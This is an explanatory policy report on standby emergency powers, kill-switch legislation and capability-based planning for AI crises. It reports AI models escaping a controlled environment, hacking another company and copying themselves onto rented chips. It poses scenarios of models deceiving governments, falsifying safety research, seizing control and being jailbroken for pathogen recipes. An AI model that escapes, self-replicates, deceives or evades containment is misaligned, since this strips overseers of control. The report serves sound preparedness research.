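# Standby emergency powers and contingency planning for AI crises

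## What standby powers and contingency plans are

A standby emergency power, or standby authority, is a legal power established in advance that officials may use only once a stated condition holds. Governments have long kept such powers for epidemics, floods and wars. A contingency plan accompanies these powers and sets out in writing who decides, who calls whom, and in what order. Since 2024, researchers have worked on extending both to artificial intelligence, mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Early preparation helps because decision-makers have little time in a crisis and should not have to negotiate from scratch, a general argument that Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, applies to AI.

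### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event involving an AI system that comes on suddenly, threatens severe harm and moves faster than a legislature can pass a law. Its speed sets it apart from most harm that AI does. Biased hiring software, for example, may hurt many people, but a parliament can take a year to pass a law against it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early study of US federal preparedness, think the government may have only days or weeks to respond effectively to an emergency. In one of their scenarios, it has to halt work on a dangerous system and secure it against theft within the first 48 hours.

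Four kinds of event come up again and again:

- Loss of control: an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. A real event of this general sort took place in July 2026, when models from OpenAI broke out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.
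- AI-enabled cyberattack: attackers use a model to find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals or power companies run, and break into hundreds of them in one night.
- AI-enabled biological attack: in a scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a company publishes a model with safeguards against questions about biological weapons. Within months somebody finds a cheap way round the safeguards, and people with far less expertise than before can make a dangerous pathogen.
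- Theft of a model: a foreign state, probably with an insider's help, copies a model that its developer had held back because the safeguards were not ready.

The definition of loss of control comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts it because it is narrow. It excludes an escape that engineers can end by switching off a few servers. He also notes that the field has no agreed definition, and others define the term much more broadly. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, a system meets the definition if, outside testing, it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

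The meaning of "emergency" is also unsettled. Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, reserves the term for events that risk severe harm across borders and exceed any single country's capacity to cope. He includes events in which officials only suspect that AI played a part, since the first signs may look like an ordinary outage. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, proposed a different test in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, whose text appears in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Under the amendment, the minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. The harm need not extend beyond Britain. But the wording would seem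 to exclude an attack by a terrorist who got the recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot and compromised no network, even if many lives were at stake.

### Where a model runs, and what an order can reach

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces using computing power, data and engineering. Somebody who obtains the file can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Running the model, which engineers call inference, requires specialised chips to load the weights and calculate with them. A frontier model with millions of users needs data centres full of these chips.

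Most users don't have a model's weights and instead reach it over the internet, either through an app or by having their own software send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can therefore block one account, slow the whole service, withdraw a single model or stop inference altogether.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. Wasil and colleagues point out that weights cannot be "unreleased". Because stolen weights cannot be recalled either, they think governments should put most of their effort against theft into prevention.

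| Where the weights are | Who can stop the model | What a shutdown order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| With the developer, while users connect through an interface | The developer | Ends ordinary use of the model |
| On rented cloud machines, after an escape or a leak | The cloud company | Ends that copy, once somebody has found it |
| In a data centre abroad | A foreign company or its government | Little, unless they cooperate |
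| Published openly, or stolen | Everyone who holds a copy | May slow further copying; existing copies still work |

The last case is a little less hopeless than it looks for the very largest models, because few people own enough chips to run one. Orders to cloud companies and data-centre operators can therefore still have an effect. Sobel's amendment provides for such orders, with directions to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them, but British officials cannot enforce a shutdown in Virginia. This matters because, as Smith (2026) observes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. The American bill applies to companies instead, and as drafted it covers only large firms that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar.

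Containment measures stop an incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher looks beyond the model to the data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots that an advanced AI system needs to keep operating. Cutting off any of these would at least partly stop the system, but containment measures vary widely in the harm they cause. Blocking an account inconveniences one customer, while shutting down a power grid endangers people on life support. If officials restore the network before the cause is removed, the incident can start again.

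### The life of an emergency power

An emergency power goes through six stages, from the law that creates it to the date it ends. Sobel's amendment is an example. The version used here was on the UK Parliament website in early June 2026, before the House of Commons had considered the amendment.

1. Delegation. The legislature hands a defined power to the executive ahead of time. Sobel's version takes two steps: Parliament would permit regulations, and the regulations would give the minister the power. A reserve bill works differently. It is emergency legislation that somebody drafts in advance but that the legislature does not enact, so that delegation itself waits for the crisis.
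2. Trigger. This is the event or finding that makes the power usable. Here it is the minister's reasonable belief that an AI-related compromise of a network poses a catastrophic risk. The minister does not have to be certain, or to wait for the harm.
3. Activation. This is the formal decision to start using the power. A trigger only permits it, and a minister who has good grounds may still decide to hold off.
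4. Use. The minister directs the shutdown, and the data centre's operator carries it out. An operator that breaks the requirements in the regulations commits an offence, and the regulations could then let officials close the premises or turn the systems off themselves.
5. Review. Within seven days the minister must lay a report before Parliament with the reasons for the direction, and must try to arrange a debade in each House. Where officials have used the enforcement powers, the company can apply to the High Court, which may cancel the requirements or order compensation.
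6. Expiry. A sunset clause ends a power or an order on a set date unless somebody renews it. Sobel's amendment has no such clause. A data centre could reopen after it had reported on the incident and taken steps against a repeat, but no date forces the matter. The bill in the U.S. Congress likewise sets no end date for an order.

Legislators enact standby powers before a crisis so that they can settle the conditions without hurry. Without a standby power, officials in a crisis look for an existing law that they can stretch. In the United States, they could use an is-informed letter, with which the Commerce Department immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. The government has already used export law in this way, in a June 2026 order that took two of the developer Anthropic's models offline.

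### Powers, plans and channels

To be prepared, the government needs plans and communication channels as well as legal powers. The plan is usually a playbook, a written plan that sets out who does what, and in what order, in a given kind of incident. Officials test it in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. The channels include named contacts, staffed telephone lines and secure connections between officials and the companies that run the models.

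Suppose that late on a Saturday, staff at a cloud company notice that a new customer has rented several thousand chips. The chips are running copies of another company's unreleased model, and nobody at that company put them there. Mengesha and colleagues use a case much like this to ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, and what legal powers would be needed to stop it.

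In a country that has a standby power but no contingency plan, a minister could lawfully order a shutdown within the hour, but the night staff have no number to call. They email a general inbox that a civil servant doesn't open until Monday, and two departments then wait for each other to draft the order. They finally send the order to the developer, which can't shut the system down because it runs on another company's machines.

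A country that has only the plan avoids that mistake because its playbook names a lead department and points to the cloud company. But nobody opens the playbook until the story is in the newspapers, and by then the cloud company's lawyers are unwilling to cut off a paying customer just because an official has asked.

If there is only a channel, the night staff reach a trained duty officer in ten minutes. The officer understands the problem but does not know whom to wake and can only ask the company to act.

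Plenty of companies would agree to that request, and for many incidents a phone call may be enough. The legal power matters when the company doubts the danger or fears that its customer will sue.

Researchers have found the gaps in this story in real governments. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a policy organisation, objects that "reporting is not response", since no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Wasil and colleagues worried about escalation, the step between reporting and response. A junior official may receive a warning and not know where to send it, or a senior one may lack the background to see why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security matter. Governments may also rely on plans made for a different kind of crisis. The Strategist's *China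 has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warns that Australia could end up using arrangements for cyber crises that suit an AI crisis badly.

Sobel's amendment would combine the three in one law. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure channels for the minister to use, and hold regular exercises to check that a direction arrives and works.

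### From a research paper to bills

The idea took shape in July 2024, when Wasil and colleagues applied methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to AI. Most of their ten recommendations concern planning and communication, including regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, resident inspectors, an emergency unit, drills, and "triggers" for putting a plan into effect. They do not include a standing power to order a shutdown, although in their scenario the government halts a model's development. Proposals in 2025 came closer to such a power. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would have a government agency coordinate emergency containment, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* called for a shared definition of loss of control and set procedures for escalation. Whittaker's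 *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that in September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. The centre wanted officials to be able to make companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. In February 2026 The Strategist described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

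Legislators in Britain and the United States considered standby powers over AI in 2026. Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI on the British amendment, which has more than ten supporters from several parties, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In Washington, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. The British government tabled its own clause in October. According to Smith, it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, and Parliament was likely to have a single day to examine it.

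## Deciding whether to prepare before the danger is clear

Under all of these proposals, a government would spend money, and sometimes take on new powers, to prepare for a crisis that may never come. Nobody knows how likely such a crisis is, so officials might reasonably prefer to wait until they know more, but most of what they would need takes longer to build than a crisis lasts.

### Building capacity now and leaving heavy rules for later

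The main statement of the case for early action comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. They want governments to build up their ability to regulate advanced AI now, and to hold back on restrictive rules until the need for them is clear. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
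- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with major military as well as civilian uses will end up under some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, so readers who reject it can skip the rest of the argument. The last assumption provides most of the case against waiting. Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write flexible laws. If, for illustration, this takes three years and the chance of a crisis is 10% a year once the danger is obvious, a government that starts only then has a 27% chance of facing a crisis before it is ready.

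A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. The holder pays a little now and decides when more is known. Regulatory capacity is valuable for the same reason. An agency with good staff and good information can regulate if it has to and hold off if it doesn't, whereas a licensing system or a ban on research is hard to undo.

Most of Winter and Bullock's recommendations would cost companies little. They would require developers to report on their most capable models. They estimate that a similar rule that the Biden administration proposed would have made about five companies send one email each every few months. They also want the government to protect employees who warn of dangers, fund its own testing and make it easier for agencies to hire experts. Finally, they suggest a "reserve corps" of industry specialists whom the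 government could call on in an emergency.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) makes a similar case for the sake of American competitiveness. It also warns that an unprepared country may panic. One catastrophic incident could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades.

Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of taxpayers' money on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for if it might help with the most important invention in history. This seems too quick. If the possible benefit is large enough, the same reasoning would justify nearly any programme, and it doesn't help governments choose between them. Winter and Bullock themselves reject a similar argument for strict precaution, based on the infinite loss from extinction,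 because the benefits of AI might be infinite too. What officials could do with their new capacity may also be a bigger concern than the money.

### Putting numbers on it

A short inequality brings these costs together. Preparing is worthwhile if

pL > qM + m

where p is the yearly chance of a crisis in which speed matters, L is the loss that a fast response avoids, q is the yearly chance that somebody misuses the preparations, M is the cost of that misuse, and m is the yearly upkeep. L is smaller than the total damage from the crisis, because even a very fast response comes too late for some of it.

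Nobody has good estimates for most of these quantities. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites plausible AI incidents that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. The figures below are invented only to show how the inequality behaves. For the shutdown power, L is the extra loss that the power avoids in a country that already has plans and channels, since many companies would comply with a phone request without it.

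| Illustrative figures | Plans and channels | Power to order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a crisis (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly benefit (pL) | $400 million | $200 million |
| Yearly chance of misuse (q) | 0.5% | 1% |
| Cost of misuse (M) | $1 billion | $30 billion |
| Yearly upkeep (m) | $50 million | $20 million |
| Expected yearly cost (qM + m) | $55 million | $320 million |
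| Result | Worth having | Not worth having |
| Value of q at which the answer flips | 35% | 0.6% |

The last row comes from solving the inequality for q, which gives (pL − m) / M. The country would be better off without the plans and channels only if officials misused them in more than one year out of three, whereas for the shutdown power the threshold is about one year in 170.

The real numbers could be very different, but the columns differ because playbooks, phone lists and tabletop exercises are hard to abuse, while a minister could use a shutdown power to close a critic's business. Preparation could still lead to leaks of trade secrets that companies had reported, or to an agency demanding far too many reports. Historical evidence is needed to judge how often governments misuse emergency powers, but with a break-even point this low, even rare misuse matters.

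Winter and Bullock accept the distinction. They deliberately left a large expansion of emergency powers out of their recommendations, although AI governance researchers had for years taken a central interest in such powers, including those in the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They illustrate the danger with the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. As they saw it in April 2026, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need the steps it took or threatened, such as forcing a company to modify a model, in a real emergency. *Radical Optionality* therefore offers good support for reporting rules and expert staff but little for a kill switch.

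The argument for coercive powers also fails when the stakes are higher. If L could be almost limitless, so could M, because a government that used its control over advanced AI to entrench itself might do harm that no later election could reverse.

Careful drafting can change the result, though. Suppose a short time limit and quick court review cut the cost of misuse to $5 billion. At the same 1% chance of misuse, the expected cost falls to $70 million, which makes the power worth having, and the break-even chance of misuse rises to 3.6%. This holds only if the safeguards don't slow the response so much that L shrinks.

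The weakest part of the case for plans and channels is L, the amount that speed would save. With p at 2%, a saving of only $1 billion would give an expected benefit of $20 million a year, which is less than the upkeep. L would have to exceed $2.75 billion to cover the upkeep, or $275 million if such crises came every five years on average. There is some reason to doubt that p is very low. LawAI (2026) notes that within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. However, a containment failure is not necessarily a crisis in which hours count, so these cases don't yield an estimate of p.

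### An excuse for having no binding rules

People who want binding safety rules today have reason to distrust a promise to regulate later, because a minister could cite the emergency power to argue that ordinary rules are unnecessary. In a post on automated compliance, LawAI says that even if both sides agree that regulation will eventually be necessary, those who favour it will not wait unless they find the other side's promise credible. They have grounds for doubt in the United States, where only 27 bills became law in 2023, as Winter and Bullock point out. A Congress that passes so few bills may never pass the heavier rules.

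Bullock (2026) replies that even people who think his strategy does not go far enough should prefer it to the status quo. His argument is fair for reporting requirements, which are themselves binding and would help with any stricter law later. It is less convincing for a shutdown power alone, which leaves developers free to build and release what they like until the emergency begins.

A stronger reply is to pass the later rules now, with a trigger for when they take effect. LawAI's example is a ban on exporting models with certain risky capabilities. The ban would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary determined that an automated system could tell which models it covered, with error rates of no more than 1% and at a price of no more than $10,000 per model. AI able to do this cheaply would presumably be advanced enough for the ban to matter. LawAI concedes that the sample text doesn't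 require the Secretary to make this determination, so an administration opposed to the ban could delay it indefinitely. A backstop date would limit the delay, but whoever picks the date has to guess how fast AI will progress.

CNAS more modestly asks officials to plan now how they would make information-sharing and testing compulsory if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. By August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US law and policy, thought voluntary reports had already failed. Arnold called for both mandatory incident reporting and government response capabilities, which suggests that emergency powers need not displace routine requirements, though they still might if a legislature passes the emergency power alone.

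### Unused plans and powers decay

When Covid-19 arrived, Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, the strategy was outdated and lacked adaptability, and nobody had ever properly tested it. The government did not apply or adapt it. An old plan looks much like a working one until somebody tries to use it, so in terms of the inequality, a government that economises on m can lose most of L without noticing.

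The remedy is to pay for keeping plans up to date. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that Lady Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, recommended a new strategy that the government would develop and test at least every three years. Three years may be too long for AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but Winter and Bullock note that its threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. A standby power with the same threshold as SB 1047 could have missed that model.

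Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. This keeps the power usable but makes it easier to abuse, since officials could redraw the definition to target a company they dislike. To reduce that risk, Winter and Bullock suggest limiting the agency's authority and having elected politicians oversee it.

### Existing law may be enough

In June 2026 the US government used an order under export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline, so a sceptic could say that it needs no new power. The order showed that *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an April opinion piece in The Progressive, was too sweeping when it complained that no government body could do anything about the AI catastrophes that Californian companies must report.

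But a law that officials can stretch to cover one case may not cover the next. A commentary from the Civitas Institute argues that the president has no legal basis for making developers submit models for vetting before release, because Congress did not write the Defense Production Act and related emergency laws for that purpose. It cites the 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. The argument applies only partly to emergencies, since vetting every new model is a much broader programme than stopping one dangerous system. Still, a company could raise the same objection in court against an improvised order, and the dispute could use up the time the order was supposed to save.

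Existing law also carries a chance of misuse. Winter and Bullock describe the Anthropic dispute as involving old powers, with conditions that Congress had written for other purposes. A narrow new statute could reduce the overall chance of misuse if it replaced this improvised use of old powers, but if it left those powers available, officials would have both.

### Laws written in calm and laws written in panic

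Legislators who write an emergency law in advance have to guess what the emergency will look like. Winter and Bullock cite the 1992 US law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. The European Union may have made a similar mistake with AI. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein found that its efforts to anticipate risks made adaptive regulation hard to develop and its AI Act hard to enforce, according to the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*. Contingency plans can also be wrong for the emergency, and Australia's cyber arrangements may be an example. According to The Strategist, when a model escapes and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour and not from a compromised system, so officials who follow a cyber plan bring in the wrong people.

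The alternative is to wait for a crisis and write the law once it is clear what the law needs to contain. Financial regulation offers the most evidence on how this turns out. Roberta Romano, a legal scholar, argues that Congress passes major financial laws after crises, when it knows little about what went wrong. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares those laws with those passed in quieter times. The crisis laws had a far greater regulatory impact, yet they often had no legislative hearing, and the House often passed them under rules that let its leaders block amendments. Poor scrutiny probably leads to worse laws, but this is an inference, because the study measures how the laws were passed and not how well they worked.

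Other researchers dispute the pattern itself. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, found that the link between crises and major laws was strong for securities law but much weaker for banking law. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a history of seven major US laws, shows that close elections and a bank merger have also set off big legislative efforts. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI law before a disaster. But the same history found that advocates rarely get a ready-made proposal through Congress without substantial changes. An early draft may still shape the law that passes. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm writes that the 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal from months earlier.

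A British case allows a more direct comparison, because the government planned a reform before a crisis and enacted it during one. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* (Van Zwieten, 2023) traces a reform of insolvency law that began with proposals in 2009. After long consultation, the government committed to the changes in 2018 but introduced no bill. It promised legislation in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and introduced a fast-tracked bill in May. Ministers assured Parliament that they had already consulted in detail on the permanent measures.

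The law nevertheless departed from the plan in harmful ways. Van Zwieten argues that one measure, which temporarily protects a struggling company from its creditors, may be unable to achieve its purpose as enacted. Another, which stops suppliers from abandoning such a company, achieved at least part of its aim but at unnecessary cost. The government promised a review within three years, but by the time such a review takes place, lawyers and courts have adapted to the new rules and the political opportunity to change them may have passed.

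The British reform is only one case, from a distant field, but it shows that a plan made in calm does not prevent a rushed law if the drafting is left until the crisis. The hardest question was when a judge should approve a rescue plan over the objections of a whole class of creditors, and the law left the courts to work out the answer. For AI, this is a reason to settle early the parts of a law that depend least on the type of emergency: who may act, on what evidence, for how long, and who reviews the decision. Officials can decide which model to stop, and how, once they know what has happened.

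## Choosing which crises to plan for and what the state must be able to do

Governments can't plan for every imaginable crisis, so they have to choose. They can rank threats by likelihood and impact and plan for those at the top. Or they can start from a wide range of scenarios, work out what officials would have to do in each, and prepare the actions that help in many scenarios or have no substitute. Defence planners have long used the second method, which they call capability-based planning.

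### Ranking threats by likelihood and impact

In Britain, each department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, for each risk it is responsible for. Officials estimate how likely the scenario is and score the harm it would do to such things as people, essential services and the economy. The full assessment is classified, but the government publishes a version, the National Risk Register. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the latest edition covers 95 risks in five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen ranks near the top, with a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years.

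This works tolerably for floods, because there are long records of them, but experts on AI disagree too much for it to work for AI crises. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a severe loss of control at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 50, the chances over five years are about 0.05% and 9.6%. The risk falls in the lowest band on the first estimate and in the same band as the next pandemic on the second. Officials would have to decide which expert to believe before they could decide whether to plan at all.

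After Covid-19, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) reached a similar verdict on the whole system, concluding that scoring likelihood and impact "may be misleading" and that the process was biased against unlikely risks with a very high impact. The government had projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. Officials had also ranked a pandemic among the top security risks for a decade but prepared for influenza, so a correct ranking does not guarantee a useful plan. A witness told the House of Lords committee about another weakness, that a large risk sits in the top corner of the chart even if it is very easy to mitigate.

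### Why AI fits the British system badly

Mengesha and colleagues, who offer the most developed alternative for AI, object to two conditions for including a risk. They write that British officials leave out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

The first objection is only partly right. The government assesses malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years because they change quickly, but it assesses accidents and natural hazards over five. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gives the same two periods for an earlier edition. The theft of a model or a biological attack would therefore get two years, while an unintended loss of control would presumably get five. Two years is still too short if, as in the earlier illustration, the government needs three to build up its capacity, because a threat identified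 two years ahead would arrive a year before that capacity was ready.

The minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 is a problem for a different reason. Some forecasts for AI are far above it, but officials need evidence for the figure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an official description of the method, under which an attack can also qualify if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain is vulnerable. A runaway AI system has no attacker in this sense, so officials would have to rely on the probability. They may also exclude a risk when they have too little evidence to assess it, or when its effects resemble those of a more likely risk. A blackout caused by an AI system could be excluded on the second ground, because the register already includes a national power outage.

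The larger obstacle is that the government treats AI as a chronic risk, a slow and continuous challenge like climate change. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to the chronic classification and to a separate register at the technology department, which includes such scenarios. The guide to the 2026 edition keeps the classification, although a model breaking out of a test environment seems to fit the guide's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that requires a sudden emergency response.

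Departments must show how AI could make acute events worse, so they give some attention to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Britain also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, so it already does some capability-based planning. In 2026 it assessed its general response capabilities. These preparations would help with the aftermath of an AI crisis, but a plan written for floods, for example, doesn't cover how to find and stop a running model.

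### From scenarios to capabilities

The method that Mengesha and colleagues published in August 2026 starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, AI-enabled biological attack, AI-enabled cyberattack, and power concentration, in which a few people use AI to gain control over everyone else.

For each class, the team chooses three yes-or-no questions, or axes. The axes for loss of control are whether the system is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The team looks for one scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers, and takes the more severe if several fit. Four classes should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives 28 for the full exercise and 29 in an appendix, so the team seems to have left some combinations empty.

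Planners use axes because they would otherwise collect whatever scenarios worry them at the time. The US government once drew up a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism. The choice of axes also affects which scenarios planners produce, but outsiders can see that choice and argue with it.

The team then writes each capability as an action on a target. "Immediate containment and cut-off" is an action and "deployment" is a target, so together they mean that a government can stop people from using a model that a company has put into service. The full list has 65 capabilities. For every pair of a capability and a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

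- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it because nothing can realistically take its place?

The rater also gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 for no noticeable difference to 3 for a change in the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure the side effects of the government's action. A 1 means the action requires only money and effort, and a 3 means the harm lasts for years or falls on people who had been in little danger. Each scenario has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

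The last step is a decision rule, which turns the ratings into a ranking. A government that wants capabilities that help in many futures without backfiring would use the no-regret rule. One that wants cover against the worst would use the insurance rule:

no-regret = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

insurance = |{s : N = 1, E ≥ 2, S ≥ 2}|

Here, s is a scenario, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The first rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, has at least some effect and does no severe damage. The second counts the scenarios at least as bad as a global catastrophe in which the capability has some effect and no substitute.

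### Scoring one capability by hand

For example, an invented capability called "cut off × rented chips" lets officials make any cloud company disconnect the machines that a runaway system is using. The table gives its rating in each of eight invented loss-of-control scenarios. The system is concentrated in the first four scenarios and widespread in the rest, and AI has improved itself in every second scenario.

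| Invented scenario | A | N | E | X | S | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An escaped model on one cloud company's chips disrupts a country's power grid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 2. A self-improved model, also at one cloud company, attacks power grids worldwide | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A model on its developer's own chips falsifies safety research | 0 | – | – | – | 1 | No | No |
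| 4. A self-improved model on rented chips deceives the governments it advises | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Copies at many cloud companies cripple banks and factories across the world | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | No | No |
| 6. Self-improved copies seize control of weapons and factories | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 7. Millions of digital assistants start to mislead their users | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No | No |
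| 8. Self-improved assistants gradually take over decisions from people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |

The no-regret score is 3 out of 8 and the insurance score is 4 out of 8. Scenario 1 counts only towards the no-regret score, because a national crisis is not severe enough for the insurance rule. Scenario 6 counts only towards the insurance score. Externalities are scored 3 because cutting off so many machines would also take down hospitals that share them.

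A government could apply other rules to the same ratings. The score would be 2 if it counted only decisive measures (E = 3, X ≤ 2) and 0 if it counted only measures that do not harm outsiders (E ≥ 2, X = 1). The result is also sensitive to individual ratings. If a second rater gave scenario 4 a 3 for externalities, the no-regret score would fall from 3 to 2.

The ratings depend on when officials act. A rater goes through the scenario in order and stops at the first moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. In scenario 1, suppose the copies start running at 10 p.m., the cloud company recognises them at 1 a.m., and they spread to a second company at 6 a.m. The rater would judge the cut-off as of 1 a.m. The deployable question is then whether a government could improvise the cut-off before 6 a.m., when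 it would become less effective. Without a legal power or a phone number it probably couldn't, so D = 0.

Neither formula includes D, which indicates whether officials can wait until the crisis to develop a capability. They have reason to prepare now when the score is high and D = 0.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They rightly put little weight on the exact ranking.

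Coordination, which means getting government institutions to act and working jointly with other countries, ranked first under most rules. The team concludes that a government could start with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. Two inexpensive steps would be to name a lead institution for each class of crisis and to check its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because four of the five require only an effectiveness of at least 2 and so were always likely to favour similar capabilities. The fifth counts only decisive measures, and under it the order changed completely. Containing deployment passed in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while getting institutions moving passed in just 4%, since coordination helps in nearly every scenario but seldom ends a crisis by itself.

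In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated necessary at once. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of them may in effect have none. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work together only 28% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each would have to work about 99% of the time. This is a problem for the advice to begin with coordination, which would be useful in other crises but would leave a government nearly as exposed to a loss of control as before. However, a "necessary" rating means that one or two people could think of no substitute, and somebody might find one in a real crisis.

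The pilot also gives some idea of what governments could leave until later. In 62% of the loss-of-control pairings, a government would need a capability that it couldn't improvise. The figure was 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do part of the work. One power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability, so either the list of capabilities is incomplete or the scenario isn't really an emergency.

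The most relevant result for standby powers is that four capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios. All four were forms of containment, directed at computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. The case for coercive powers may therefore depend on the very worst crises, while the case for plans and contacts holds across most crises. This conclusion is tentative even by the pilot's standards, because the team had not yet rated the severity of its cyber scenarios.

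The method also leaves out the risk of misuse, which was the deciding factor in the earlier comparison between plans and shutdown powers. Externalities cover only the side effects of a measure that a government uses in good faith, so anyone who uses these rankings to argue for a new power has to account for the risk of misuse separately.

The method also gives every scenario equal weight, so a capability that helps in five far-fetched scenarios ranks above one that helps in two likely ones. Planners can add weights, but then they need the forecasts that the method was meant to avoid. It seems best to use the method to decide what belongs on the list, and to use rough probabilities, with their uncertainty clearly stated, to divide the budget.

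### Gaps in American preparedness

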